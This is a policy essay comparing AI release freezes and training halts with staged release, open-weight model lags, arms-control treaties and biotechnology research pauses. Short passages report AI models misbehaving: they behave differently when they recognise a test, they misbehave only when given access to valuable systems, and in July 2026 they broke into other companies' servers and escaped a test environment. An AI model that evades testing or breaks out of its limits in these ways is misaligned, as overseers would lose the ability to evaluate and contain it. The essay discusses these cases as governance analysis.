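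People who were involved disagree about what the staged release of GPT-2 taught. OpenAI now presents it as an example of the outsized caution that its old view required. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who helped plan the release, objected that it was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, because the company released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, as Fortune (2025) reports. The lack of misuse can't settle this, because it would be unsurprising whether the model had always been harmless or the delay had given people time to prepare. But the stages did give OpenAI evidence about a weaker version before it released a stronger one, which a single launch could not have done.

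### How society adapts

Users and institutions can also learn from a release. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it spreads. The paper divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. A training moratorium acts on the first step, a deployment freeze on the second, and adaptation on the other three.

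In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails and get into a company's computers. The company can limit the harm in ways that don't require a weaker AI model. It can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise such emails, and limit how many people can open its most sensitive files. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, which can reduce the value of anything the criminal still steals.

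Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle:

1. People identify and assess the risks.
2. They look for possible responses and compare them.
3. They put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work.

Some of the information for this cycle comes before release, from records of computing power and tests for dangerous capabilities, but evidence of how people use a model and what goes wrong comes mostly after. A freeze cuts off much of that evidence for new models, although the public can keep learning from older ones. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually, to give society more time to respond.

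A few extra months may not achieve much. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. But governments can sometimes act before a release. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread widely.

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, describes the time available for this work as an "adaptation buffer". If K is the date when people have a clear forecast that a dangerous capability is coming, and W is the date when it becomes widely available, then

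buffer = W − K

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that nobody can push W back forever. The first model with a given ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, and often within a couple of years someone can run an equivalent on a gaming chip. Bernardi and colleagues give the early example of GPT-3, which took at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. To keep a fixed capability from everyone, governments would have to watch ever smaller groups and eventually individuals.

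Toner would rather use the buffer well, and suggests helping power and water companies improve their computer security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring disease outbreaks. She stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She also supports modest delays to widespread access.

A deployment freeze can give defenders more time to prepare for a model's abilities by delaying when they become widely available. If the developer also keeps quiet about what its unreleased models can do, defenders learn of those abilities later too, and the benefit may disappear. For example, a company that withholds a model for six months gives defenders six months' notice if it describes the model's abilities on the first day, but may give them none if it says nothing until the last day.

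Toner limits her argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI takeover.

### What everyday use does not reveal

Sycophancy was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it in a weekend. Rare faults are harder to find, which partly favours wide release. If a fault affects one user in a million each week, a one-week trial with 50,000 users has about a 5 per cent chance of producing even one case. Over the same week, 500 million users would produce around 500 cases, though somebody would still have to recognise and connect them.

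If the fault can cause a catastrophe, though, even one case may be too many. Ordinary conversations may also never produce the conditions that trigger the fault. A misaligned model that misbehaves only when it has access to valuable systems could answer billions of requests for recipes and homework help without showing any sign of danger. Months of good behaviour in public are therefore useful evidence about the next month of similar use, but much weaker evidence about a new kind of use.

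Gradual release also depends on being able to withdraw a model, which a developer can't do once it has published the weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that the developer also can't monitor users or improve the safeguards after that. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with published weights, to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Because the weights are public, nobody can remove this ability from every copy of the model.

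Learning from public use also puts users at risk without their consent. OpenAI's users did not know they were testing a more sycophantic model. Those who came for help in a personal crisis had the most to lose, and OpenAI's rollback could not undo the effects of advice they had already taken. A trial with volunteers is fairer, though people who volunteer to test software may differ from the people it is most likely to harm.

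### How far limited release and published tests can go

A developer can learn a good deal from use without opening a model to everyone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes giving some staff a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment, though the lessons came from internal use.

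The findings from a limited release depend on who takes part. Project Glasswing's partners were well placed to learn how good Claude Mythos Preview was at finding software flaws, but unlikely to discover how it responds to a lonely teenager. A trial meant to find faults like GPT-4o's would need a broad mix of ordinary users, weeks of use, and questions that go beyond whether users enjoyed the conversation.

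The developer also has to keep control of the weights. When Meta made the weights of its Llama model available to researchers on request, someone leaked them online within a week, as Bernardi and colleagues note.

People can learn about a model they can't use from published test reports. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* points out that Anthropic issued a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview on the day it announced it would withhold the model. Such a report helps with the first step of adaptation, because defenders learn what kind of threat to expect. But it can't show how millions of people will use the model, and it usually covers only the faults someone thought to test for. OpenAI could have published every automated test result for the April update without revealing the problem.

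Outside testers could fill some of the gap, but they work under poor conditions. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some say they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with a cap on use. They also depend on companies' goodwill, and the models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A deployment freeze would remove the time pressure and could require better access, so it might improve this work considerably. It would not stop models from behaving differently under test. Since models can do harm before release, some evaluators want outside testing to start during training.

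Limited release and better reports could probably reveal much of what public use does about security flaws and failures at work, because a few hundred skilled users can learn a great deal about these problems. They would reveal less about how people come to rely on a model over months, or how schools, courts and employers respond to one.

### How long a freeze could keep a capability from the public

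If the leading developers alone stop releasing models, others will eventually offer similar ones. The best guide to how long that takes is how far open-weight models, whose weights are published, lag behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between its release and that of the first public closed model with an equal or better score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.

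Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In the United States, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, one of the same models, was about four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall.

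The table applies these lags to a model that a leading company would have released on 1 January 2027 but withholds under a freeze.

| Basis for the estimate | Lag | When an open-weight equivalent arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall (Raschka) | 64 days | Early March 2027 |
| Average for early 2026, overall (Epoch AI) | 4 months | May 2027 |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | May to August 2027 |
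| Ergo, overall (Raschka) | 175 days | Late June 2027 |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | July to August 2027 |

A freeze by the leading developers alone would therefore keep a given capability from the public for between two and eight months, most likely four to seven. The upper end comes from CAISI, which estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier.

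The true lag may be longer. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's overall measure, but the government testers' report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it well below the newest closed models at hacking.

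The freeze could also slow open-weight developers, who could not study a withheld model or train on its output. The estimates are most reliable for the first model a company withholds, because to match later ones, these developers would have to advance without a leading public model to copy.

Some developers may also choose to leave out a dangerous skill. Moonshot deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Such choices could keep a skill unavailable for longer than the overall lag suggests, but only until one capable developer decides to include it. Theft or a leak of the withheld model could also make the skill available at any time.

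Several months would be enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but a country would need much longer to rebuild the security of its power grid. If the same companies extended the freeze beyond several months, people who wanted the capability would get it from models that nobody can monitor or withdraw, while the closed versions, with their safeguards, stayed off the market. The cost would not deter many attackers. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 to run with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed models it matched or approached.

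A freeze would have to bind open-weight developers as well to hold back a capability for longer. Adding only the Chinese companies would extend the delay by about three months, according to Raschka's figures, because Amazon's model was that far behind Moonshot's.

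## Weapons treaties that ban use, testing or development

A freeze that bound both American and Chinese developers would probably need an agreement between governments, which have a century of experience with such agreements on weapons. Some treaties forbid only the use of a weapon, so a state may still build and store it, much as a company under a deployment freeze may still train and keep models that it can't release. Other treaties ban testing, or ban development and possession altogether, and these are closer to a training moratorium.

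| Treaty | In force | What it forbids | What it leaves lawful | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | 1928 | Use of chemical and biological weapons in war | Research, production and stockpiles | None |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 1975 | Development, production and possession | Research and defensive work | None |
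| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | 1990 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Smaller underground tests | Measurements at the test site |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 1997 | Development, production, possession and use | Peaceful and protective work with chemicals | By an international body |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | 1998 | Use and transfer | Research, production and possession | None |
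| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Not in force | All nuclear explosions | Simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion | Monitoring stations now; site inspections once in force |

### The 1925 ban on using poison gas

Diplomats in the 1920s settled on banning the use of poison gas partly because they saw no workable way to control its production or the research behind it. In 1920 Britain raised the question of poison gas with the League of Nations' military advisers. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), the advisers replied that limits on peacetime production would not restrict use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. Many of the chemicals also had commercial uses. When the United States proposed a ban on exporting war gases in 1925, delegates objected that countries without a chemical industry would have no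 way to counter countries that had one.

Instead, on 17 June 1925, delegates signed a promise, barely a page long, not to use gas or "bacteriological methods of warfare". By April 2025, 146 states had joined. The parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", so a state attacked with gas could reply with gas, and the ban did not apply against an enemy outside the treaty. Many governments said so explicitly when they joined.

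States needed weapons to exercise their right to retaliate, so the Protocol gave them a reason to keep some. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet Union regarded the Protocol as a promise not to strike first, and pursued an offensive biological programme because the treaty banned only use. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) describes how most of the powers that had fought the First World War were again making poison gas in bulk by the 1930s. The budget of the US Chemical Warfare Service rose from $2 million in 1940 to over $1 billion in 1942. In Japan, the ban encouraged interest in biological weapons. Shiro Ishii, an army surgeon, read his country's report on the Protocol and argued that such weapons must have great potential, or nobody would have prohibited them. He went on to run Unit 731, a research centre with about 3,000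 staff.

Breaches were fairly easy to detect, since a gas attack leaves casualties and witnesses, but the treaty had no means of enforcement. Italy used mustard gas in Abyssinia in 1935. The Japanese army used chemical weapons more than 2,000 times in China and also spread disease there, although Japan had signed the Protocol without ratifying it. Iraq used gas against Iran and against its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s.

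The great powers did not, however, use their stocks against each other's armies in the Second World War. Grunden and Tuovinen call the Protocol a qualified success at best, and think that fear of retaliation and the practical drawbacks of the weapons may explain much of the restraint. The breaches support the first explanation, because Italy and Japan used gas on opponents who had little ability to retaliate in kind. Restraint that came from fear of retaliation would not carry over to AI, because one company's unreleased model doesn't deter a rival from releasing its own.

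Zanders gives the Protocol more credit, because it established a norm that later treaties could build on. This offers some encouragement to supporters of a release freeze as a first step towards a wider halt. But the wider ban took another 47 years for biological weapons and 68 for chemical ones.

### The Soviet programme behind the 1972 convention

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and the country destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain had presented a draft treaty against biological weapons in July 1969. The draft banned research and provided for on-site checks, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to Leitenberg's written testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).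 The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975 (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention*).

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, a state must never "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether the work is legal therefore depends on its purpose. A vat of anthrax bacteria may be lawful if it is used to make vaccines rather than weapons, but an outsider can't tell its purpose by looking at it. A training moratorium that exempts safety training will also be hard to verify for this reason.

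At the end of 1971, months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production. Grunden and Tuovinen put the workforce at up to 60,000. A former deputy director of the programme put it at about 70,000, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that claimed to make antibiotics and veterinary products. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

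It had also built at least seven or eight standby factories, which together could have started making thousands of tonnes of biological agents within a year of an order. A count of finished weapons would have badly understated what the country could do. Inspectors face a similar problem with a compute overhang, because a count of trained models leaves out idle chips and improved methods.

Outsiders knew very little about the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* cites a history that judged US intelligence on it in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". In April 1979 a faulty air filter at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated animal feed and refused to let Western observers investigate. The best evidence came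 in 1989, when the head of a major laboratory defected to Britain. Even then, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, but it did not close the programme.

Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons program had existed. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories to visitors, but talks on how to arrange the visits ended in 1996. Leitenberg said in 2014 that three of the laboratories were still closed and that nobody outside could tell whether offensive work continued in them.

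Explanations of why the Soviet Union signed a ban while preparing to break it are still partly guesswork, because Russia has kept the documents secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, stresses the influence of Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov seems to have warned that the United States would use genetic engineering, then a new technique, to create deadlier germs. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov wanted support for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind, and saw its military uses as the only quick way to get it. Several former weapons scientists told interviewers that he wanted political power and money for the researchers he favoured.

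His warning was persuasive because many officials did not believe Nixon. When a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Security officers told Soviet scientists that the American programme was continuing in secret. An American deception operation had encouraged that belief by feeding false reports of a hidden programme to Soviet intelligence until mid-1971. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the operation may have further encouraged the Soviet programme. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that it did not affect the decision.

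A ban without inspection therefore allowed states to cheat and gave those that complied no good way to prove it. A developer that paused training by itself would also have no good way to prove that it had stopped, and its rivals might continue because they suspected that it was still training.

The United States and Britain had given up their offensive biological weapons programmes before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, and they did not resume them. But American officials had concluded that these weapons had little military value, which made them easy to renounce. Soviet leaders came to think the opposite, and the Soviet Union violated the convention until the country dissolved.

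### What inspectors added

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997, has the verification system that the biological treaty lacks. Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that they do.

All but four countries have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its members have destroyed every chemical weapon they declared. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023, as the OPCW (2023) confirmed. Inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. Nearly all of it came from Russia, which had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes, and the United States, which had declared nearly 30,000, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The United States originally had ten years to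 destroy its stock and took 26.

Syria shows the limits of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2013 under heavy international pressure and handed over 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents. The OPCW (2026) has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. But investigators found that Bashar al-Assad's government had kept some sarin and mustard gas and used them, along with chlorine, during the civil war (Arms Control Today, *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*). Officials now suspect that more than 100 other sites may have been part of the programme.

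Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors look more widely. In May 2026 they reported dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (Associated Press, 2026). By August they had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, quoted in Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026), doubts that a fully accurate declaration will be possible.

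Inspectors were very good at confirming that a government had destroyed the weapons it listed, but much worse at finding those it had left out. In Syria, they found hidden bombs only after a change of government. Inspectors of AI companies would likewise find it easier to check a model on a company's register than to discover one the company had never mentioned. Even so, the Chemical Weapons Convention removed tens of thousands of tonnes of weapons that the Geneva Protocol had allowed states to keep, and Syria's hidden stock was probably a small fraction of what it surrendered.

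### Nuclear test bans

A test ban falls between a ban on use and a ban on development. Designers can keep drawing up new weapons but can't explode them to see whether they work.

The first attempt to stop nuclear testing was an informal halt, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. By the end of that year the Soviet Union had set off more than 50 explosions, including the largest in history. Nuclear powers carried out about 180 tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

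The rebound in nuclear testing after the halt is perhaps the closest historical parallel to the rush that critics of a temporary training moratorium predict. The rebound was large, but it didn't fully offset the pause. Countries carried out about 250 tests from 1959 to 1962, or just over 60 a year, compared with about 115 in 1958. This comparison overstates the pause's effect, though, because the powers hurried to finish tests in 1958 before the halt began.

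The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned the nuclear tests that outsiders could detect most easily. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, while an underground one can resemble an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union would accept only three. The two sides dropped underground tests from the treaty rather than settle the difference. Lawmakers who regulate AI at release have similarly chosen to cover what is easier to detect.

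The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China did not sign it. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. The treaty did little to slow new designs. The superpowers moved their tests underground and used them to develop warheads small enough for one missile to carry several. About three quarters of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests were underground.

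In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries kept larger warheads and continued to develop new ones. Designers could test a large warhead at reduced yield and calculate how the full version would behave. OpenAI similarly predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller training runs.

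The threshold also caused a long dispute over measurement. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the strength of the tremor, using a relation of the form

m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend partly on the local rock. Tremors travelled more strongly from the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, than from the American site in Nevada. If b is 0.8 and an analyst uses a value of a that is 0.4 too low, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2. A lawful 150-kiloton test would then look like one of about 470 kilotons. During the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many seismologists blamed the calibration. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

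A limit on perplexity could cause the same kind of dispute for as long as each company measures its models on its own code.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions of any size. It can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Monitoring stations built for the treaty already operate around the world and detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, but the five older nuclear powers announced no explosions for more than 25 years after 1996, so the treaty had considerable influence without being in force.

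This broader halt did slow new designs. For decades after its last test in 1992, the United States refurbished or modified warheads it had already tested rather than fielding wholly new ones. It spent heavily on supercomputers, powerful lasers and experiments that use nuclear material without setting off a nuclear explosion. These taught scientists a great deal about existing warheads, but military planners would take a risk by relying on a radically new one that nobody had exploded.

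A test ban does much less against simple weapons. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that design. A training moratorium would be stricter than a test ban because a large training run creates the model as well as showing whether the method works, so a developer can't skip the run and still build the model.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments agreed on a protocol against lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had put such weapons into wide use. The protocol forbids states to use them or transfer them to anyone. It doesn't forbid research, production or possession, and it has no inspectors. It also permits lasers that blind people by accident while serving a lawful purpose, such as disabling an enemy's optical equipment.

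A Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser for sale that year. The United States had been developing one too, but the Pentagon cancelled it around the time of the agreement. The transfer ban was useful because an arms maker can't easily advertise a product in secret. Weapons that dazzle people temporarily remained lawful, and armies continued to develop them. Outsiders would struggle to tell some of these from the banned kind without testing them, since the only difference can be power and range.

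The ban on use seems to have held, with no confirmed case of an army using these lasers to blind soldiers on a large scale. The ban was also easy to keep, because few armies depended on the weapons and armies had other ways to disable an enemy. The protocol is encouraging evidence that states can act early, but it is little guide to whether they would give up something as useful as a frontier model.

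### Where the comparison with AI fails

Disarmament inspectors could confirm that a chemical shell had been destroyed by watching a machine take it apart. They couldn't confirm the destruction of model weights this way, because other copies could remain after one was deleted. But frontier AI training is easier to inspect than biological weapons work, because it takes a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons work in plants that looked like drug factories. A ban on large training runs might therefore be easier to check than the ban on biological weapons has been, at least until developers can reach the same capability with much less computing power.

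"Use" also means something different for AI. The Geneva Protocol left states with stockpiles of chemical weapons, which mostly sat in depots. A state can threaten its enemies with stored nerve gas, but the gas doesn't help its chemists invent a better weapon. A company that withholds a model from release can still use it every day, including to design its successor.

Weapons can do harm before anyone uses them in war. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people after workers failed to maintain a filter, and fallout from nuclear tests was a major reason for the 1963 treaty. An AI model, unlike a pathogen or a bomb, can also choose its own actions during training or a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into other companies' servers. A treaty that banned the release of AI models but allowed training and testing would therefore also need rules for test sites,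 covering internet access, monitoring and who can shut a model down.

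## Biotechnology: halted experiments and halted market approvals

When biologists learned to splice genes from one species into another in the 1970s, they put off some of their own experiments until they had agreed on safety rules for the laboratory. Forty years later, the US government stopped paying for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous. Both halts resemble a training moratorium because they were meant to keep people from creating something hazardous.

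Two other cases are closer to a deployment freeze. The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops for more than five years but still allowed research on them. Several countries let scientists edit the genes of human embryos but forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

| Halt | What stopped | What could continue | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Other gene splicing | 7 months |
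| Virus research, 2014–17 | US funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Exempted projects and work with other funding | 38 months |
| GM crops, 1998–2004 | New EU approvals | Research, field trials and sale of products already approved | About five and a half years |
| Human germline editing | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Embryo research in several countries | No end date |

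### Gene splicing and Asilomar

Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford suspended one line of work before the joint halt. In 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus suspected of causing cancer, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, urged Berg to stop the experiment. Mertz dropped it, and Berg suspended that line of work. In 1972 Mertz found an easy way to make the hybrid DNA, but she destroyed what she had made without putting it into bacteria.

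Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how this restraint let other scientists overtake Berg's laboratory. In 1973, Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco used Mertz's method to copy bacterial genes in *E. coli*. Later that year, they and another of Berg's students did the same with frog DNA. The restraint did not prevent the technique from being developed, and Cohen and Boyer became its legal inventors.

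The joint halt began on 26 July 1974, when Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

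They asked only for careful thought before anyone spliced other animal DNA into bacteria, so work like the frog experiment could go on. Cohen and Boyer both signed. The signers acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also called for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and for an international meeting early the next year.

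Many scientists protested, but the halt was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the evidence for this is that no breaches are known. The halt was easy to keep because it covered a narrow set of experiments in a small field and scientists could expect a decision within months.

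About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975, with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed that recombinant DNA research should resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. According to *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), they still wanted to defer some experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes. They also ruled out growing more than ten litres of bacteria whose spliced DNA could make harmful products.

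NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976, two years after the letter. They set four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and three levels of biological protection. At the middle biological level, scientists had to use weakened bacteria of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A dense culture can hold a billion bacteria per millilitre, or 10^13 in ten litres. If all of them escaped,

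expected survivors = 10^13 × 10^−8 = 100,000

Weakened bacteria were therefore not enough for large batches, and scientists needed physical barriers as well.

Scientists learned how dangerous gene splicing was only after the halt, by working under the guidelines over the next few years, and NIH relaxed the rules as the dangers turned out to be minimal. The seven-month halt was long enough because biologists could agree on ways to contain an organism whose risks they did not yet understand. AI developers have no containment that is as well tested, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its models got out of a test environment.

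Commercial interest grew even during the halt. A few weeks before the letter appeared, Stanford's licensing manager had noticed a newspaper article about bacteria that might one day make insulin. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. In the race that followed to clone the insulin gene, a team at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new guidelines. Yi sees little evidence that the rules effectively controlled the technology once companies and universities were competing for products.

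Congress passed no law on gene splicing. NIH could withhold grants from academic scientists who ignored its guidelines, but it had no such leverage over privately funded companies.

### The pause in funding for virus experiments

Influenza researchers first tried a voluntary halt. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, and two teams had altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both teams, agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year.

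The government's pause followed a series of accidents in 2014, when federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. On 17 October the U.S. government (2014) stopped new funding for projects that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread among them through the air. This is a type of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties.

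NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out new and continuation funding for affected work. The government stopped work it had under contract but could only ask scientists who already had grants to pause voluntarily, as the U.S. government (2014) explained that November. It had no power over private research, but its funding gave it some reach abroad, where the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier had to shelve already approved bird flu projects.

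The head of a funding agency could exempt research from the pause if it was urgently needed for public health or national security. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, the pause covered 21 projects, 10 of which later received funding through exemptions. That many exemptions could mean that officials were too lenient or that the pause was too broad.

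The 2014 U.S. funding pause seems to have been too broad at first. In GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014), researchers complain that it interrupted work on MERS during an outbreak. One flu scientist had received an order to stop projects that included tracking circulating viruses, although the government said it did not intend the pause to affect such surveillance.

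Officials planned to finish a new policy within a year. They took 38 months:

1. Scientists discussed the risks at symposia in December 2014 and March 2016.
2. A contractor delivered an analysis of risks and benefits in April 2016, and the government's biosecurity advisers made recommendations in May.
3. The White House told departments in January 2017 what kind of review they needed before they could fund such work again.
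4. The health department adopted its own review that December, and NIH lifted its pause the same day, as NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) records.

The new review covered any experiment likely to create a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Among other conditions, there had to be no safer way to answer the same question. The pathogen also had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, since preparing for a disease that could only come from the experiment itself would be of little use.

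Some scientists objected that nobody can know what an experiment will create before doing it. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, replies that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to rely on forecasts, because it makes no sense to finish an experiment to find out whether to start it. The case for limiting large training runs depends on the same reasoning.

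Forecasts leave room for dispute, though. NIH decided that neither the pause nor the later review applied to coronavirus research it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It did require work to stop if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. Critics later argued that the project plainly was gain-of-function research. Epstein attributes part of the dispute to the term "gain-of-function", which some people used for any increase in a virus's harmful properties and others only for research that required the special review.

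The review also seems to have covered very little of the relevant research. The health department assessed only four projects under it in seven years, approving two with changes, funding part of a third and rejecting the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of those 63 misunderstood the definition or most of the work was never reviewed.

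In May 2025, an executive order again suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, turned the suspension into a ban on funding the most dangerous kind. An independent board must review borderline projects. Scientists who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

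According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that the agency had paused in 2025 were to stay paused until it had rules for carrying out the policy. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, warned that the policy's broad definitions would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Twelve years after the first pause, the ban still doesn't cover privately funded research, and according to the policy, Congress would have to act to change that.

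### Europe's stop on new GM crops

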